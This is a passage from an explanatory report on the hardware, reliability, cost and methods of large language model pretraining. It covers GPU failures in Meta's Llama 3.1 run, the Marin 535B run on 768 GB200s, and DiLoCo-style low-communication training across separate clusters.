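In another respect, the estimate is too pessimistic, because it assumes that participants send every gradient at full precision after every batch, which low-communication methods avoid. The 5,000 years therefore reflect how badly the ordinary method suits the internet and are not a lower limit on training time over the internet. With the ordinary method and ten minutes for each exchange, the largest model a home connection could handle would have about 600 million parameters.

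### How one chip can stop 16,384

Thousands of GPUs are linked to train one model, so a single fault can stop the entire job within seconds. If one GPU breaks down in the middle of a step, the other seven in its server stop because they need its partial results. The next stage of the pipeline then gets no input, and soon the whole copy of the model is idle. The other 127 copies can finish their own texts, but then they stop too, because the gradients they need from the idle copy never arrive.

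Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, on top of 47 planned ones for maintenance or changes to the job. Faults in the GPUs, including their memory, caused 268 of the unexpected ones, software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35. The newsletter writer dblalock (2024) calculated that one GPU failed for every 3,300 days of GPU time. At that rate, a run on 16,384 GPUs loses one more than once every five hours on average. Engineers also have to shut down a server to replace one of its GPUs, which takes seven healthy ones out of service.

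After a failure, the job restarts from its last saved state and repeats any work done since. Saving more often reduces this repetition, but the GPUs pause for each save. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the average interruption took less than about 17 minutes of training time. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant work by hand. Meta had written much of that software itself, including tools to locate faults that produce no error message. For example, a broken link inside a server may show up only as a transfer that never finishes.

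A slow GPU can do more harm than a failed one, because the job keeps running and nobody notices the problem. Meta found that a single slow GPU could hold back thousands of others. *RAPID-LLM* warns that a weak network link at a critical point can also noticeably slow the whole system, an effect that models of healthy networks miss. Training speed varied by 1–2% over the day with the weather, since warmer chips run more slowly. Because the GPUs all work and wait together, their power draw could change by tens of megawatts in an instant, such as when they all paused to save.

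Failures become more disruptive as jobs grow. At Meta's failure rate per GPU, a synchronous job on 500,000 GPUs would stop about every six minutes, which is too little time to restart properly. Larger jobs therefore need more reliable parts or a way to continue without the broken ones.

### Runs and sites since 2024

Later runs are much bigger. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 3.5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, all from 2025. Grok 4 used about 13 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B and is still the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, though probably no longer the largest run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 would be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 100 times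 Llama 3.1 405B's. A growing part of training compute goes to reinforcement learning and to generating training data, which are easier to spread over separate machines than pretraining is.

The sites have grown just as fast. By Epoch AI's count, the most computing power at one site rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. By November the largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it worked as efficiently as Meta's cluster did, it could repeat the Llama 3.1 run in about 18 hours and the Grok 4 run in ten days. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

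The largest site by power capacity is Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. Epoch AI, which published these estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, warns that about one in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

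A site this large rarely runs only one job, and its owner may run many experiments and serve customers alongside a big training run. Still, labs use these sites for their most important models. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training its next model at the first Abilene site, according to quotations collected in *GPT 6*. Some frontier runs span several sites, but those sites are large clusters with dedicated links between them.

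### Slow links and too few chips

People often explain why scattered GPUs can't train a frontier model by pointing to the slow internet. That is only half of the explanation. Suppose someone invented a perfect method of communication, so that GPUs anywhere in the world could work together as smoothly as in Meta's building. They would still have to do all the arithmetic. The table gives the time this would take if each H100 did 400 trillion useful operations per second, as in Meta's run:

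| H100s, with perfect links | DeepSeek-V3 (3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34 years | 380 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 3 months | 3 years | 40 years |
| 16,384 | 6 days | 67 days | 2.4 years |
| 200,000 | 12 hours | 5.5 days | 72 days |

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its training times could easily be twice as long in practice. Even so, 1,000 H100s have enough compute to train it within a year. If they were connected by home internet lines and used the ordinary training method, the data exchanges alone would take 5,000 years, which faster links would greatly shorten. Training Grok 4 on a single server would also take 5,000 years, but faster links wouldn't help, because the links inside the server are already excellent and eight chips are far too few.

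An owner with too few chips can't make up for the shortage just by training for longer. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects that trend may end around 2027, partly because chips keep improving. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, as it has since 2023, any run longer than about two and a half years would finish sooner if the owner delayed it and bought newer chips. A bust might slow that improvement and make longer runs worthwhile, but it is very unlikely to justify 40-year runs.

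Anyone who can afford enough chips can usually afford the network links between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each step would take about five seconds, and the sites would have to exchange gradients for a 72-trillion-parameter model in a quarter of a second. That requires connections of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Yet the 4,800 kilometres of fibre and the switches would cost only about $410 million, compared with about $150 billion for the servers. Permits and the extra engineering might be bigger obstacles than the money.

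Network links can still delay a wealthy builder for a while. In September 2026, *В крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска* (Jin, 2026) reported that optical links and network equipment had become the main limit on adding GPUs to Colossus 2. More production can relieve this shortage of parts.

Small owners, by contrast, have poor links, but software can partly make up for that, and Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth won't limit training over the internet any time soon. However, it doubts that such projects can gather enough chips this decade. The largest network it found in December 2025 had about 1/300 of the throughput of a frontier data centre. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, which simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly half the compute used for the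 Llama 3.1 run.

Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent. Its miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that the same sum would pay for a site capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. But miners earn money for each unit of work, and nobody has found a way to pay contributors to a training run of that size. A glut of computing power would make it cheaper to take part. The 200,000 H100s in the table's last row were a little over 1% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, so a bust could release that many. Someone would still have to combine them in one project while richer companies bid for the best clusters.

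The final run also uses only part of a developer's compute. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the big companies spend a lot of their compute on experiments to find out which training methods work best. Before its big run, Meta trained a series of small models, using up to 10²² FLOP each, to predict how large the final model should be. It predicted 402 billion parameters and built a model with 405 billion. One server with eight H100s could do the largest of those experiments in about five weeks, but would take 380 years to train the final model. Cheap GPUs would therefore put this kind of research, though not the final run, within reach of many more people.

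## Marin 535B: what a cluster of 768 GPUs can train

Clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs fall between a single server and a frontier site, and a lender might keep one whole after a neocloud failed. In 2026 the open lab Marin used a cluster of this size to pretrain a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Marin began at Stanford University in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now employs its ten full-time staff. They publish code, data recipes and training curves during a run, so outsiders can see how it uses time and compute.

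The run started in mid-August and ended on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated the compute. CoreWeave supplied it as 768 GB200s, Nvidia's version of the B200 for large racks.

### A model that could finish by December

The model's size depended heavily on the schedule. Dial (2026) writes in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the GPUs became available on 15 July and that the lab wanted the best possible model by December. The lab allowed about 25 days to get its software running on the new hardware, 80 days for training and 15 days for delays.

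A GB200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At the 21.5% MFU that Wojdyla reports, 768 of them can do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 80 days. The finished run took close to that amount, about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 × 23 billion active parameters × 18 trillion tokens. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ for a plan with slightly more tokens.

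The same compute could have trained a model with twice the active parameters on half the tokens. Marin chose few active parameters and many tokens, about 780 per active parameter, compared with 39 for Llama 3.1 405B. Such a model takes less compute to run, which suits the reinforcement learning the lab had planned for it.

Each week before launch, the team asked whether to start training or spend another week raising the MFU. A week's delay uses up about 9% of the time for an 80-day run, so it is worthwhile only if the extra work raises the MFU from 21.5% to more than about 23.5%. The team could also make some improvements after training started.

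Dial worried more that the run would fail or miss the deadline. Marin had already trained two mixture-of-experts models, with 129 billion and 67 billion parameters. Both ended within 1% of the predicted loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and neither had sudden spikes in loss. The new design stayed close to the designs of those models because a bigger change would have made those results less useful as evidence.

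The team also trained a "scaling ladder" of four smaller models, the largest with 27.7 billion parameters, to forecast the big model's loss at each stage. The ladder used only about 1% of the final run's compute, according to Huxiu, but it showed that long runs could become unstable, which the team fixed by penalizing extreme outputs. In tests on the new GPUs, a rarer numerical error made the output layer's weights collapse in about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps. The main run had about 390,000 steps, so it could have hit this error dozens of times.

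The text was free to download, but preparing it took a lot of work. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a collection of 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens, most of them from a handful of labs that publish their data. Software removed 2.1 trillion tokens of duplicates and 14 billion that overlapped with benchmark questions. The team sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality, then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to sample from each group.

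### How fast racks allowed a bigger model

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 535 billion parameters needs about 8,600 GB of memory during training, and a B200 GPU has about 199 GB. Marin could rely on 64 working GPUs in each rack of 72, which together have about 12,700 GB.

Marin first planned to use fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each GPU stores a slice of every layer. To compute a layer, a GPU collects the missing slices from the others, runs its own texts through the complete layer, and then discards the slices it collected. The largest model Marin could fit in one rack this way had 360 billion parameters.

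The borrowed weights take up too much memory in a mixture-of-experts model. The experts held about 97% of the 360-billion-parameter model's parameters, and under FSDP every GPU has to collect all of a layer's experts. In the 535-billion-parameter version, the experts in one of the 48 layers take up about 22 GB. Each GPU's share of the training state takes up 134 GB, which leaves 65 GB for borrowed weights, intermediate results and everything else. GPUs often fetch the next layer while they compute the current one, so borrowed weights could fill 44 GB of the remaining 65 GB.

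Expert parallelism keeps the experts in place and sends the tokens to them, so no GPU needs a full set of experts. If 64 GPUs share a layer's 384 experts, each GPU holds six. Marin could therefore increase its total parameters from 360 billion to 535 billion while keeping the number of active parameters about the same.

This method works well only over very fast links. Each GPU in Marin's run handled about 65,000 tokens per step. Marin compressed each token to 3,072 numbers before sending it, half the original size, so a message to one expert takes about 6 kilobytes. Each token goes to eight experts, which makes 3.2 GB per layer, and the results coming back make another 3.2 GB. Over 48 layers, forward and backward, each GPU sends about 620 GB per step:

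| Link | Speed per GPU | Time to send 620 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack | 900 GB/s | 0.7 seconds |
| Between racks | 50 GB/s | 12 seconds |

Each step took about 18 seconds. The expert traffic takes up a small part of that time if it stays inside a rack, and it can partly overlap with the calculation, but it would have taken up most of the step if it had crossed between racks. The slower links between racks can still carry gradients, which need to be exchanged only once per step. If each rack held a full copy of the model, as the memory and batch figures suggest, each GPU had about 17 GB of gradients to share, which would take about a third of a second to send each way.

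Another problem arises when too many tokens are assigned to the same expert. Marin's software set a fixed limit on how many tokens each expert could process, and any extra tokens skipped that expert. Wojdyla reports that 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments were lost this way. Two experts in each layer process every token, which limits the damage. Huxiu reports that in earlier experiments the losses rose from about 7% to 40% when the team lengthened the texts from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. A batch of long texts contains fewer different texts, so more of its tokens are assigned to the same experts. Marin therefore began with short texts and lengthened them late in the run, after it had changed the way GPUs exchanged tokens.

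For a buyer in a bust, an intact GB200 rack is much more useful for this kind of model than the same computing power in separate older servers. The training state of Marin's model would fill at least fourteen servers with eight H100s each, so much of the expert traffic would have to use the slower network between them.

### What the run would cost to rent

Training on 768 GPUs for 80 days takes about 1.47 million GPU-hours. The lab had the GPUs for 113 days (2.08 million GPU-hours), from 15 July to 5 November, because it also needed them to port and test its software.

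The table uses $11 per GPU-hour as the current price, the middle of SpaceX's November range for small Blackwell clusters. Half of that, $5.50, is close to the median price providers were already advertising for recent chips, though perhaps not for a cluster of this size.

| Period | GPU-hours | At $11 | At $5.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only, 80 days | 1.47 million | $16.2 million | $8.1 million |
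| Delivery to end of pretraining, 113 days | 2.08 million | $22.9 million | $11.5 million |

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, allows a rough check on these figures. It puts the cost of a run with half of GPT-3's compute at about $0.5 million on GB200s. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so Marin's run would come to about $8 million at the same cost per operation.

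Preparation and testing before launch added about $7 million at the higher price, and an inexperienced team would probably need more time. Salaries make up a larger share of the cost as GPUs get cheaper. Ten engineers at $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million a year. That is well below the rent at either price in the table, but about twice what the 80 days of training would cost at $1 per GPU-hour, which is about $1.5 million.

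### What other clusters could train in 100 days

The calculation for Marin's cluster works for any other:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × MFU × time in seconds

In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), 1,000 GB200s at 21.5% MFU do 1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.215 × 8.64 million, or 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table gives the total for other cluster sizes, each with an example of a mixture-of-experts model that would use all of that compute. No example trains on more than 23 trillion tokens, about what Marin had left after removing duplicates. An owner with more GPUs could train on more tokens by repeating some of the text or finding new text.

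| GB200s | Compute in 100 days | Example model | Comparison | Rent at $11 / $5.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 billion active parameters, 12 trillion tokens | Slightly less than Marin's earlier 32B model | $6.6 million / $3.3 million |
| 1,000 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 30 billion active, 23 trillion tokens | Slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 | $26 million / $13 million |
| 4,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 120 billion active, 23 trillion tokens | Almost half of Llama 3.1 405B | $106 million / $53 million |
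| 16,000 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 480 billion active, 23 trillion tokens | 1.8 times Llama 3.1 405B; an eighth of Grok 4 | $422 million / $211 million |

An owner of H100s would need about 2.3 times as many chips at the same MFU. The table also assumes that each chip works as efficiently in a large cluster as in a small one. That is roughly true on good networks. NVIDIA found that each GPU kept at least 97% of its speed when a DeepSeek-V3 training job grew from 256 GPUs to 1,024.

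Marin's cluster is far too small to train a current frontier model. If the largest run of late 2026 used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the earlier extrapolation from Grok 4 suggests, 768 GB200s would need about 430 years to complete it at Marin's efficiency, and more than 90 years even at their theoretical peak. Finishing it in 100 days at Marin's efficiency would take about 1.2 million GB200s.

Microsoft's MAI pretraining run also had a low MFU, 20% on 8,192 B200s according to Lockwood, so Marin's was not a sign of amateur work. The Microsoft run processed 30 trillion tokens in 459 hours and used 3.76 million GPU-hours, about two and a half times as many as Marin. Starting the job, saving its state, repeating lost work and other delays brought the total to 510 hours. Microsoft's cluster, about ten times the size of Marin's, thus finished a larger job in about three weeks, which leaves time to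 try again if something goes wrong.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to a model's quality, because some teams use it much more efficiently than others. Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. It then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger, which used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Marin's run. The resulting model predicted text better than every publicly available open base model. Predicting text well does not guarantee good answers or useful work as an agent, but the result suggests that a cluster of Marin's size could train a much stronger model with a better training recipe.

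Mirendil-Base, another pretrained model, reportedly cost less than $10 million in compute. At $5.50 to $11 per GB200-hour, that would buy at most 0.9 to 1.8 million hours, so the run may have been about as large as Marin's. A well-funded startup can already afford a run like this, and halving the rental price would let more universities and smaller companies afford one too. Whether they would get a good model for the money depends heavily on how much they know about training.

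### Borrowed and shared machines

Marin's previous large run shows the problems a team can face with less suitable hardware and fewer people. In the summer of 2025, Marin trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters on 6.4 trillion tokens, using TPUs, Google's own AI chips. According to Marin's retrospective, the run began on four groups of interruptible chips, which Google could take back at any time. When spare capacity ran short, the team went down to three groups and had to shrink the batch to a size divisible by three. It later moved the job to a reserved block of older chips.

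According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one full-time engineer kept this going, mostly while working on other things. The blog describes the interruptions as predictable and recovery as almost automatic, but Google has an interest in making its chips look good. Marin co-founder Hall, however, concluded in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that one person was not enough to look after a large run on pieced-together, interruptible hardware, especially once problems arose in the training itself.

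The worst trouble came from the model's design. The model's loss kept spiking, and after 80,000 steps the team could no longer avoid the spikes. They limited the size of updates, skipped suspicious ones, rebuilt the optimiser's records and tried a different optimiser, but none of this worked for long. They then added QK-Norm to the partly trained model, an extra step that keeps the numbers inside the attention calculation from growing too large. The model recovered within about 10 billion tokens and had no more spikes.

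Two data mistakes then spoiled the final stage of training. An old copy of a maths dataset included questions from GSM8K, a common test of school mathematics. The copied questions had a different format from those in the test, which made the model's score much worse. A poor shuffling method also put similar texts next to each other. The team fixed both problems and repeated the whole stage, discarding about a trillion tokens of training. The discarded training had used roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Marin later needed to pretrain a 67-billion-parameter model.

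The finished 32B model averaged 65.2% on 19 tests, ahead of the fully open OLMo 2 32B at 63.2% and behind the open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B at 68.1%. On MATH, a harder mathematics test, it scored 15%, compared with Qwen's 36%.

Domyn, an AI company based in Milan, is working with a much larger public machine, the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany. Domyn and two German Fraunhofer institutes belong to a consortium that aims to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes tests on JUPITER of a model with 952 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Hundreds of research projects share the machine, which was designed for many kinds of scientific work. Its GPUs can exchange data at 150 GB per second within a node of four, but at only about 25 GB per second between nodes,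 half the speed of the links between Marin's racks.

At first, each GPU processed 90 tokens per second. The consortium then rearranged the optimiser's data to eliminate most of its network traffic, moved intermediate results into the neighbouring CPUs' memory and made many smaller changes. These raised the speed to about 1,300 tokens per second per GPU on 384 GPUs. By the six-FLOP rule, that is an MFU of about 26%, up from less than 2%.

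At the original speed, training on 18 trillion tokens with 384 GPUs would have taken more than 16 years. At the new speed it would take about 14 months, or about 100 days on 1,600 GPUs if the efficiency held. Slow links between nodes therefore don't rule out a trillion-parameter model, but working around them takes engineering that the buyer of an unusual secondhand cluster might have to repeat. The tests measured only training speed, not how good the finished model will be.

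Domyn also plans to expand its own supercomputer in southern Italy. It raised about $1.1 billion for the expansion, roughly 90% of it in debt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*). A bust could make its next GPUs cheaper but its loans harder to refinance.

### How good the models are

As of early December 2026, Marin does not appear to have published benchmark scores for the finished 535B model. Before the run, it published a forecast of how well the model would predict text in Paloma, a standard collection of test documents, and in early September Hall wrote that training was closely following the forecast. This shows that a small team can plan a large run reliably, but not how the model compares with the open-weight models that other labs already offer. The model also still needs post-training before it can be a useful assistant.

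The best available evidence about quality comes from Snowball, a Marin model with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. Marin pretrained it on 10 trillion tokens using 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute of the 535B run. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the post-trained version is about as good as GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. By Marin's estimate, that puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

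Before post-training, Snowball already beat the 32B model on the tests Marin had used when it launched that model, with a tenth of the compute. Marin made this improvement in roughly a year, through a better design, better data and more experience. A new owner of cheap GPUs could copy much of the recipe, since Marin publishes it. But Snowball's lag is a reason to be wary of pretraining a model mainly for its abilities.

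Pretraining has other benefits. Researchers who pretrain a model can know exactly which texts it was trained on and study how its abilities develop during training. A government can choose which languages its model covers, and a company can avoid depending on another developer's licence. A glut of computing power would make all of this cheaper, but it would add much less to the abilities already available unless the new owners also had a recipe like Magic's.

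### What the free GPUs did not provide

The Huang Foundation's gift gave Marin enough chips for this run, but the lab still had to find people and write software. Hall reports that Marin grew from one full-time employee to ten after it joined Open Athena. Different people led the model design, the data and the evaluations. The lab also had to move its whole training system from Google's TPUs to Nvidia's GPUs within weeks.

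Marin writes its training code in JAX, Google's programming framework. According to Huxiu, the team found no expert-parallel software fast enough for JAX on GPUs, so it wrote its own. NVIDIA made its JAX software nearly ten times faster within six months when training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s. The latest version performs about 1,025 trillion operations per second on each GPU, about twice what Marin achieved on its slightly older chips. If better software doubled the training speed of a team's own model, the team would gain as much as from a second cluster of the same size.

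Better-funded teams have had similar trouble. The US company Arcee AI pretrained Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, in 33 days. The run used 2,048 B300 GPUs and 20 trillion tokens, according to Sirovatka (2026) in *Trinity Large & torchtitan*. That is about 1.6 million GPU-hours, slightly more than Marin used, for only about 60% as much arithmetic. The team had extra faults because it was the first to use its cluster, and upgrading one piece of software could slow training by a tenth. Someone who bought a cluster after a year of use might avoid some of these early faults, provided the machines stayed in place along with the people who knew their weaknesses.

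By the time Marin had a reliable pretraining system, its biggest gaps were in post-training. Feuer writes that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and that the open software for it is immature compared with what frontier labs use. Other young AI companies buy private datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams to write their own software. Marin chose to work in the open with public material, and produced more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball in search of a good one. The released version descends from a chain of 14 models, most of which improved overall but got worse on at least some tests.

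Post-training can also need a large cluster. Lockwood reports that a reinforcement learning job for Microsoft's MAI model used 4,096 GPUs to generate attempts and another 768 to update the weights. Updating the weights alone therefore used as many GPUs as Marin had for its entire pretraining run.

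## Decoupled DiLoCo and the Core Automation run: training one model across separate clusters

A buyer in a bust might own several medium-sized clusters in different cities instead of a single one like Marin's. The links within each cluster would be fast, but those between clusters would be much slower. With ordinary data parallelism, the clusters would spend most of their time waiting for one another's gradients. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each cluster train alone for a while before they combine their results. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023 and have since published two major extensions.

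### One round of DiLoCo

1. Every cluster starts with the same full copy of the model and gets its own share of the training text.
2. Each cluster trains its copy in the usual way for a fixed number of steps, *H*. Its GPUs exchange gradients with each other at every step but send nothing to the other clusters, so the copies drift apart.
3. Each cluster subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is its net change over the *H* steps.
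4. The clusters share these differences and average them.
5. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, treats the average as if it were a single gradient and uses it to update the starting weights.
6. Every cluster replaces its copy with the updated weights and begins the next round.

If θ stands for the model's weights and there are *M* copies, the update rule is:

- Change in copy *m*: Δₘ = θ(old) − θₘ
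- Average change: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ *M*
- New weights: θ(new) = OuterOpt(θ(old), Δ)

The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from the old weights, which gives the average of the copies. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds, so the weights move further when successive rounds change them in the same direction.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 1.00, and two clusters lower it to 0.90 and 0.96. The average decrease is 0.07, so plain averaging would give 0.93. With a momentum of 0.9 and an outer learning rate of 0.8, the first update lowers the weight by 0.8 × (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07), or about 0.11. The new weight is about 0.89, slightly lower than either cluster's value. This works much better than plain averaging in practice, but the theory behind it is incomplete because the average change is generally not the gradient of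 any function.

### How much less data the clusters send

At 2 bytes per parameter, a full set of changes to a model with 12 billion parameters is 24 GB. Sending it over a line of 2 gigabits per second (Gbps), or 0.25 GB per second, takes 96 seconds. Ordinary training would add that delay to every step. If the clusters share their changes only once every 24 steps, the delay averages 4 seconds per step. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts that average to 1 second.

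The same two measures would cut the 5,000 years that Epoch AI calculated for training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size over home connections to 26 years, because exchanging 4-bit numbers every 24 steps, instead of 32-bit numbers after every step, reduces the traffic by a factor of 192. On a 10 Gbps business line, the time would fall from 32 years to about two months. Low-communication training therefore makes little difference to what a household can do with a model of this size, but it could make training feasible for someone with a few clusters and good commercial lines.

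In the original DiLoCo, the connection between clusters is idle for most of each round, then every cluster has to send changes for the whole model at once and wait for the result. Streaming DiLoCo, the first extension, divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. With 24 fragments and a 24-step cycle, the clusters exchange one fragment per step. In the 12-billion-parameter example, that is about 1 GB per step instead of 24 GB all at once. The clusters also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a step or two later.

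Streaming DiLoCo still requires all the clusters to keep pace with each other, so one slow or broken cluster holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this constraint. A central program called the syncer holds the shared weights on ordinary CPUs. It collects each fragment from whichever clusters are ready, updates it and sends it back, without making any cluster wait. The syncer can update a fragment with a contribution from just one cluster, but if there is time, it first waits briefly for more, because an update based on more text is more reliable.

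The syncer also has to decide how much each cluster's contribution should count. It uses this weighting:

Weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

A cluster that processes twice as many tokens in the same number of steps therefore gets four times the weight. If a cluster breaks down, its weight is zero until it returns. After a long absence, it copies the current model weights and optimiser state from a healthy cluster while the others keep training.

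Splitting the work among many clusters also makes the averaged change too small, because the changes from different clusters point in almost perpendicular directions and partly cancel. With eight clusters, the average is about a third as long as each change (1 ÷ √8). The team fixed this by averaging the lengths and directions separately, then recombining them. With 16 copies of a small model, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7% to 54.5%.

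### What splitting does to the model

Low-communication training is useful only if the finished model is about as good as one trained in a single cluster. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the difference for seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained each size with ordinary data parallelism and with one, two, four and eight DiLoCo copies that synchronized every 30 steps. Every method had the same total number of tokens, about 20 per parameter, and the team tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with ordinary training:

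| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even a 1.1% difference corresponds to a substantial amount of compute. The study's results for ordinary training suggest that using eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters raises loss about as much as cutting compute by a fifth. Using four copies is equivalent to cutting it by about 5%.

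A single DiLoCo copy (first column) doesn't divide the work, yet it beats ordinary training at every size because the outer optimiser itself helps. The owner of a single large cluster could use that optimiser too, so one copy is also a relevant baseline. Splitting the work raised the loss in all these tests, but by less in larger models. With eight copies, the loss was 4.0% higher than with one in the smallest model and 1.5% higher in the largest.

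The team used the trend to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, without tuning them again. As predicted, DiLoCo beat ordinary training at both sizes, with less than a hundredth of the communication. That is encouraging for anyone who can afford only one attempt at a large run. However, the 10-billion-parameter model took only about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 200 times less than Marin's 535B run.

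With eight copies, Decoupled DiLoCo performed about as well as ordinary training. At 9 billion parameters, it averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for ordinary training, and 55.3% on image benchmarks, compared with 56.2%. It also worked for mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters, although there was some reason to expect trouble because each cluster can balance the load among experts only for its own text.

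### Google's measurements and simulations

In April 2026, Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, announced that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over 2–5 Gbps links. Data-centre operators can often get that much from existing internet connections. The announcement also gave several comparisons with ordinary training, some of them from simulations:

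| Result | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a 12-billion-parameter run over four regions | More than 10–20 times slower | About the same as in one data centre | Real run |
| Link speed needed for a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centres | 198 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | Simulation |
| Useful time on 1.2 million chips with frequent failures | 27%, or 58% if the job can shrink around failures | 88% | Simulation |
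| Average benchmark score | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real training |

The benchmark scores closely match the detailed results for a 5-billion-parameter model that Google trained on a trillion tokens, so they appear to belong to that model. The paper reports only speed for the 12-billion-parameter run. That run used eight copies of the model, with three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The researchers describe the speed comparison as somewhat contrived, because a company planning ordinary training across regions would have reserved much faster links. Still, the run showed that the exchanges between copies could fit entirely within the time the chips spent calculating.

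The figures of 198 and 0.84 Gbps are the link speeds at which chips would spend 95% of their time calculating, if each step took one second. Without 4-bit compression, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbps. The rest of the saving comes from sending one fragment at a time and allowing it to travel during the calculation. In the simulation, the required speeds depended heavily on the length of a step and the number of sites:

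| Simulated 5-billion-parameter model | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 data centres, 1-second steps | 198 Gbps | 3.3 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps |
| 8 data centres, 5-second steps | 40 Gbps | 0.68 Gbps | 0.17 Gbps |
| 2 data centres, 1-second steps | 113 Gbps | 1.9 Gbps | 0.49 Gbps |
| 2 data centres, 5-second steps | 23 Gbps | 0.39 Gbps | 0.10 Gbps |

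A test on a 2-billion-parameter model supports using 4-bit numbers. Compared with 16-bit numbers, they raised the loss by only 0.09%, although the average score on image benchmarks fell from 36.6% to 34.4%. Two-bit numbers raised the loss by 32%, so this simple form of compression can't go much below 4 bits.

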